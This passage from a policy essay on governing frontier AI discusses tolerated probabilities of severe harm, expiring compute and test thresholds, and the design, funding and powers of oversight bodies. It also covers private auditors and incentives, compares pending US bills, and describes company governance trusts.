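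The term "incident" can keep the same meaning for decades, so counting incidents would help check whether other safeguards were working. But the count is a poor main target for irreversible disasters, because it would register the first one only after it was too late to prevent it.

### A tolerated yearly probability of severe harm

Nuclear regulators faced the same problem of rare disasters and set limits on their probability. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that they stay within that limit. American nuclear operators must show that the annual chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000, and that of a large radioactive release below one in a million.

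Britain gives numbers a smaller role. Its nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators must keep reducing risks until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. In aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen less than once in a billion flight-hours.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has applied this reasoning to human extinction. As quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he takes one in ten million a year as the tolerable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that the limit for extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He says current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of around one in 1,000. The same article attributes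 far higher estimates, of 10 to 25 percent, to three technology executives, though these are not yearly figures.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should choose the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, because this is a value judgment that engineers can't make for everyone else. No major jurisdiction has done so. The paper notes that AI is entering work such as emergency response and medical triage, where society has no agreed failure rate and no record of past accidents to derive one from.

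A regulator could check such a rate for narrow uses. If a triage system made no dangerous errors in 3,000 realistic and independent trials, that would be fairly strong evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 cases. Nobody can run trials of human extinction, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no reference class, or set of similar past events, from which to estimate the odds. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but there are no earlier cases of AI wiping out a species.

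Engineers also produce very small probabilities by combining larger ones. If two independent aircraft systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so their failures are not independent, and an attacker who finds one flaw can use it against all of them. Even nuclear estimates can be too optimistic. At least five commercial power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although three of those were at Fukushima and many of the reactors were never subject to the American limit.

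A probability keeps its meaning over time better than any of the other units. One in a million will mean the same thing in 2050, whatever models look like by then. But a developer could lower its estimate by leaving out an inconvenient scenario or hiring experts who worry less about the risk, and a regulator would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

The outcome would therefore depend on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer had to show that its model's extinction risk was below one in 100 million, it probably couldn't release anything. If the government had to show that the risk was higher, it could probably never stop a release. Nuclear regulators put the burden on the company, and they can do so because nuclear engineers have agreed on ways to meet it.

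Anthropic put more of the burden on the government in a draft bill that leaked in October 2026. The government could block a model only if there was an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). These figures define severe harm clearly but set no limit on its probability. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) complained that the draft let companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the more practical objection that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety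 bill after a safety backlash*.

### A lasting goal and units that expire

A workable law could set a maximum yearly probability of a defined severe harm. This would state the goal well, but the probability is a bad measure of progress, so regulators would work with limits based on compute and test scores, which are useful for tracking progress but don't express the goal well. These limits would expire unless renewed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* also recommends leaving most thresholds and test methods out of primary legislation, because AI and safety practices change too fast.

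Existing AI laws contain parts of a statutory target system. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without passing a new law, and a Californian state department must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Neither law sets an overall goal that anyone could use to judge these changes.

An independent adviser could supply that judgement. The best-known proposals for an expert body on AI are modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the science for governments. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a panel to assess AI and predict its development, so that governments would have an impartial source of facts (Global Relay, *Global debate on AI regulation gathers pace with call for international panel*). A body modelled on Britain's Climate Change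 Committee would also recommend a number, which ministers would have to accept or publicly reject.

Each year the adviser would publish three kinds of limit: the amount of compute that brings a model under the rules, the test scores that require extra safeguards, and the rate of incidents that triggers a review. It would explain how each limit serves the statutory goal and list the existing models that each limit covers. Ministers would have three months to accept the advice or publish their reasons for departing from it, and parliament would then vote.

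If ministers missed the deadline, the adviser's limits should take effect automatically. Otherwise a government could weaken the rules by doing nothing, much as the Knesset ended its commissioner's work by leaving the post empty. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, one missed yearly update would leave the threshold three times too high. Yearly updates would take up parliamentary time and make planning harder for companies, but with updates every two years the threshold would be nine times too high before each update, or 100 times on Ho's best guess.

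British ministers can easily adopt strict carbon caps because the caps bind governments 12 years later. AI limits would affect companies almost immediately, so the ministers who adopted them would face the complaints themselves. They would probably choose weaker limits, but they would also be less able to promise a strict limit and leave a later government to carry it out.

Frequent updates would also give opponents more chances to weaken the rules. New Zealand's government rejected its adviser's recommendation, published its reasons and lowered the methane target. An AI law could make this harder by requiring an amendment to the statute and a delay of, say, a year for any update that let more capable models escape the rules. An update that kept the same abilities under the rules would need only an ordinary vote. Loosening should remain possible, because some dangers may turn out to be smaller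 than feared, or defences against them may improve.

The list of covered models would help to expose a disguised loosening of the rules. Suppose ministers raised the compute threshold tenfold and called it an adjustment for larger models. If the compute needed for a given ability had meanwhile fallen threefold, the new threshold would be 30 times the compute now needed to match a model at the old threshold.

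Ministers could still use scientific uncertainty to weaken the rule. New Zealand's ministers got a lower methane range by asking scientists a narrower question than the original law had posed. A minister responsible for AI could similarly choose a convenient estimate from a respectable range. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the threshold should drop to a tenth of its level each year, but if it falls only twofold, the threshold should drop by half. A minister who preferred the second estimate could set a threshold five times higher after one year and still claim not to have loosened the rule. The law would therefore have to require that the adviser's estimate be used to decide whether a change loosens the rule.

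## Appointments, funding and powers for an AI oversight body

A law that limits AI risk needs somebody to apply it after the government that passed it has left office. The founders of an AI oversight body have to settle its legal basis, appointments, funding, powers and review date, and think about who would defend it. Older institutions offer some guidance on each point, but AI is an unusual industry to oversee. About five companies develop frontier models, few people outside them know how to test one, some test results would help attackers, and new models come out every few months.

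### A statute of its own

The American and Australian records suggest that a statute helps an agency survive, and neither the American AI centre nor Britain's institute has one. But a statute didn't save most of the US Agency for International Development's programmes, and technical details in a statute soon go out of date. A statute for an AI oversight body should probably set out the body's purpose, its access to models and a duty to publish, and leave test methods and thresholds to rules that officials can change.

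Legislators may also give an existing body's work to a new office. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on federal oversight of frontier AI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentioned the existing centre. The bill gave the main job to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, so the centre's staff and testing agreements would have had no secure place in the new system.

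### Who chooses the head

Under the July bill, the commerce secretary alone would have appointed this under secretary, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. Appointment by one person is quick, which matters for a centre that went months without a permanent head in 2026. But it also makes it easy to appoint someone who doesn't believe in the job, as the new ministers did at the Lake Office. Requiring Senate confirmation would force the government to defend its choice in public, but senators could leave the post empty, as they did with seats on the National Labor Relations Board.

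Agencies with fixed terms and party limits tended to last longer in Lewis's data, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress probably can't protect the head of a federal AI regulator from dismissal. It could still write a rule for vacancies, such as one that puts the most senior career official in charge after 90 days. Under such a rule, the Knesset could not have ended its commissioner's work by failing to fill the post.

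Israel also required candidates to have spent two years out of politics. An equivalent rule for AI would require time away from the developers, which would exclude many of the best candidates because so few people have tested frontier models anywhere else. The oversight body would lose less expertise if its head instead had to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer.

### Annual votes, levies and endowments

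An annual budget gives a hostile government a quiet way to weaken a body. The Welsh commissioner, who depends on ministers for funding, is one example, and Lewis's figures suggest that agencies last longer when the White House doesn't review their budget requests. The case for annual votes is that elected politicians should decide what public bodies cost.

The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have raised the American centre's budget from $10 million to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 and let it charge fees, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. In American budgeting, though, such a figure normally only permits the spending, and Congress still has to vote the money each year.

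A levy on developers would make the oversight body's funding depend less on the legislature's budget vote. American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of their products since 1992, and this income has grown with the reviewers' workload. Thousands of companies make drugs, but if only five AI developers paid the levy, a single company might supply a fifth of its regulator's income. The law should therefore fix each company's share by a formula, so that nobody can bargain over it.

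An endowment would protect an oversight body from both politicians and companies. At Norway's withdrawal rate of 3 percent, providing $100 million a year would require about $3.3 billion, which is a lot to ask of a legislature at the start. The annual payout would also buy less testing each year if specialists' pay rose faster than prices. Legislators could still spend any part of the endowment that wasn't locked, as they can in Alaska, where the fund is split into protected and spendable accounts. A levy with a guaranteed minimum for several years looks like the better choice for AI.

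### Powers that somebody will defend

Rose's finding that guardians of medium strength last longest rests on very few cases, so it can't settle how strong an AI body should be. The most basic power is a right to test models before release, because without access the body would have nothing to report. Developers have given access voluntarily so far, but they can stop. A power to block releases would provoke much more opposition than a right to test. In the United States, a law could at least attach published standards and a right of appeal to the commerce secretary's existing power under export controls.

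Advisory bodies such as Britain's Climate Change Committee usually have influence because anyone can read their advice. Secrecy would weaken that influence for an AI oversight body, which can't publish instructions for getting round a model's safeguards. It could publish whether a model had met the standard, and give the details to a legislative committee with security clearance.

The people most likely to defend the body are those who gain from its work. OpenAI has asked for more money for the American centre, and a company that needs approval before a release has good reason to want a well-staffed office. Auditors would also gain. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the July bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its auditing provisions, according to Capitol Releases. If the law makes audits compulsory, auditors will depend on them for income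 and fight repeal. This would be the kind of policy feedback that Alaska's dividend created, and it would have the same weakness, because auditors would defend the audit requirement whether or not the audits were strict.

### Rules that expire

Some people make a good case that early AI rules should be easy to undo. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, notes that experts disagree about where AI is heading and that new institutions are hard to change. What governments build first will limit what they can do later. Policy feedback also protects bad rules. For example, a large developer that has paid to comply may want to keep a rule that shuts out smaller rivals.

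Ball's (2025) draft bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require openness from frontier developers and set a three-year national "learning period" to prevent a patchwork of precautionary rules.

The case for making provisions easy to repeal is strongest for technical limits. The July FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that may miss dangerous models within a few years. The case is weaker for testing capacity, because a government can repeal a bad rule in a year but may need several to rebuild a team of specialists. Parliamentary majorities in Britain and New Zealand can already undo almost any law, so founders of an oversight body there have less reason to make repeal easier than founders in the United States, where a mistake in the law could last for decades.

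A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is the usual compromise. If the legislature rarely acts, the clause makes the law much less likely to survive. Suppose Congress passes a law on the subject in 30 percent of its two-year terms, and is then as likely to end the rules as to keep them. A permanent law would have an 85 percent chance of surviving a term, compared with 15 percent for a law that expires at the end of the term.

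Sunset clauses have had different outcomes in two American programmes. The fees that drug companies pay to fund reviews of their products expire every five years, and Congress has renewed them every time. The federal programme that inspected chemical plants for their security against terrorists lapsed in July 2023, although the industry supported an extension and the House had voted 409 to 1 for one three days earlier. Drug companies would wait longer for decisions on their products without the fees, but chemical plants could keep operating without inspections, so nobody faced an immediate loss when the Senate failed to vote.

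For AI, sunsets are therefore safest on provisions that developers want. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years. After that, developers would have had to return to Congress and offer something for its renewal. The duty to admit testers should have no expiry date, but a power to block models could reasonably have one, because it is the power a later government could most easily abuse.

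### What Congress can still do after *Slaughter*

Wilf-Townsend notes that in 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body, AI company leaders repeatedly endorsed the idea before Congress. Congress can no longer create such a body, but it can still give duties to an agency under the president's control and let others act when the agency doesn't.

Asterisk gives the example of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court. A hostile department could still reject the complaint quickly, but it would have to do so on the record.

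Congress could also hire its own experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which the president didn't control, but a new congressional majority defunded it in 1995. Such an office can investigate and report, but the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. State regulators can enforce state laws, though federal politicians keep trying to override those laws.

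### The case for private auditors

The remaining option is a third-party auditor, a private body that the state licenses or approves to check a developer's safety practices. Supporters have usually made the practical argument that private firms can pay specialists more than the civil service can and change their methods faster. Wilf-Townsend adds a political argument. If the government awarded licences for several years and had to follow a formal process to end one, a cabinet secretary could not dismiss an auditor's director at will.

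Auditors would also give the public another source of information. In the June dispute over Anthropic's two withdrawn models, an auditor could have helped outsiders weigh the government's claims against the company's. Wilf-Townsend would have the government supervise the auditors and keep its own national security reviews. He also warns that courts may limit how much power Congress can give private bodies.

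In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*, published by the newsletter Transformer, Freedman proposes separating measuring AI from deciding what to do about it. Accredited private testers would do much of the measuring, under standards from Congress or regulators, and report to the American centre. Politicians would decide how much risk is acceptable and when to fine a company or stop a model. Freedman hopes that Congress, the states and the public could all act on the same findings, so that one administration couldn't suppress them. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of testing.

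The separation helps only if the findings reach people outside the administration. The centre answers to the commerce secretary, who might withdraw accreditation from a tester with unwelcome results. A president also wouldn't have to wait for the testers before acting, and the Commerce Department would probably have acted against Anthropic without an auditor's report.

Private testing has spread quickly. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, through Senate Bill 315 (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Connecticut chose a pilot programme in which state-approved organisations assess AI systems. A pilot has less effect at first, but the state can compare several auditors before it relies on any of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports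 that the White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop that demand more easily than Illinois could repeal its law.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that many of the methods auditors would need do not exist yet. It also objects that, with only about five frontier developers as possible clients, private testers might be slower and less independent than government ones.

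### Who pays the auditor

Auditors face a conflict of interest if the company they check also chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particles in smoke, but the true figure was 59 percent.

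From 2009 to 2011 the researchers changed the audit system for about half of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the rest to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

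The experiment is unusually strong evidence because it assigned plants to the new system at random. It can't show which change mattered most, since the plants got them all together, but a simple calculation suggests why the changes would reinforce one another. If an auditor expects $2 million of future work from a developer that likes its reports, and a second tester rechecks one audit in ten, a false report is profitable unless the penalty if caught exceeds $20 million. If the regulator assigns and pays the auditors, the developer has no future work to offer, and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter false reports.

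All of this is harder to copy for AI. An inspector can repeat a chimney measurement with the same probe, but the result of an AI test depends on the set-up, so an auditor whose finding didn't hold up could blame the method. Random assignment is also less effective with five developers and perhaps as many auditors, because each auditor will soon be assigned to the same company again. Auditors may also hope for a job at a company they audit, and paying them from the common pool doesn't remove that incentive.

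Even so, the Gujarat rules are a useful minimum. A law that tells developers to hire an auditor, as the White House has told them to, lets developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies in Gujarat did before the experiment. Wilf-Townsend also mentions the rating agencies that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, and thinks a badly designed system of private auditors could easily be worse than a good public agency.

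### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. The table rates how well each feature would withstand a hostile later government, based mainly on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

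| Feature | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Strong: a statute | Strong: a statute | Strong: a statute |
| Control of the regulator | Weak: part of the Commerce Department | Weak: part of the Commerce Department | Weak: part of the Commerce Department |
| Source of test results | Medium: private verifiers | Medium: private verifiers | Weak: government evaluators inside companies |
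| Power over models | Medium: can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Strong: approval before release | Strong: binding standards and a power to block |
| Sponsors | Weak: one party | Weak: one party | Medium: two Democrats and a Republican |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three would probably still depend on later votes in Congress for funding. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has the most interesting provision for review, because Congress's audit office would have reported every year on whether the private verifiers were independent.

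Under that version, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, a licensed organisation would judge whether a very large developer's safety plan was good enough, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. Having both checks is better than having one because a company can faithfully follow a useless plan. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers nowhere to report a violation. Trahan's revision no longer overrides stronger state laws, but Obernolte, the Republican who had led the original with her, has not signed on to it.

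Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. Companies with models waiting for approval would have a reason to keep the office that grants it open and well funded, much as drug companies do with their regulator. But a president who controlled the office could delay one company's approval and speed up another's.

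Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let the American centre make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and hold developers liable for unintended harm to others. Its sponsors describe it as a minimum that states may exceed. Celeste Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

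The SAFE AI Act's strong powers might not last, however. It would put testing, standards and the power to block a model inside one department, so a later president could relax all three by replacing a few people. Most of its measures would also start only 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in spring 2027, they would begin shortly before the presidential election of November 2028, and the next president would inherit a system too new to have many defenders. The liability rules would be the most durable part, because people who suffered harm could sue without the president's help.

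Combining the bills would probably give the best protection. Government evaluators could work inside the companies, as in the SAFE AI Act, and auditors assigned and paid by the regulator could run some of the same tests. A government that wanted to hide a bad result would then have to silence both groups.

### An act of Parliament for Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute would score worse than any of the three bills on legal basis and powers, because it has no statute and no right to test models. Its parent ministry funds it, and no law sets a schedule for reviewing its work.

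If the institute were established by statute, ministers would have to ask Parliament before closing it. That is a modest obstacle for a government with a majority, though British agencies with more independent legal forms did tend to last longer. Parliament could also protect the institute's head from dismissal, as it has done for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic forecasts. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss that office's chair.

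Parliament could fund the institute through fees on AI developers, as the Financial Conduct Authority does with the firms it regulates. But the largest developers are American and might respond to a British levy by delaying the release of their models in Britain. A legal right to test models carries a similar risk. Companies now share information that no law would force them to give, and they might start giving only the legal minimum, much as witnesses in Wales feared that public bodies would stop cooperating with a tougher commissioner. Parliament could address this by putting the right of access into the statute but letting ministers activate it only if a developer refused to cooperate. The statute should also require the institute to publish an annual report and ministers to respond to it, so that a government that lost interest would have to acknowledge it in its response.

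### Trusts and foundations inside companies

AI companies have tried to bind their future leaders. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and gain the power over time to choose most of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trustees have appointed directors, but they don't appear to have had a public dispute with the company's managers, so it is unclear who would prevail in one.

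OpenAI's charter was tested in November 2023. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) recounts how the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because it thought he had not been candid with it. The board had the legal right to do so, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, secured safety commitments before they allowed the restructuring. The foundation can't easily drop those commitments on its own, but it hasn't yet tried to overrule the company on anything as serious as Altman's dismissal.

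Caputo suggests protecting the safety teams below the board that supply its information. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive appointed the group that decided which dangers the board would hear about. Caputo would have the board approve these appointments, protect the members from removal, and fund their work from money that doesn't depend on the company's growth. *Slaughter* covers only federal officers, so a developer could still give its safety staff the removal protection that federal commissioners have lost, though its board could later withdraw it.
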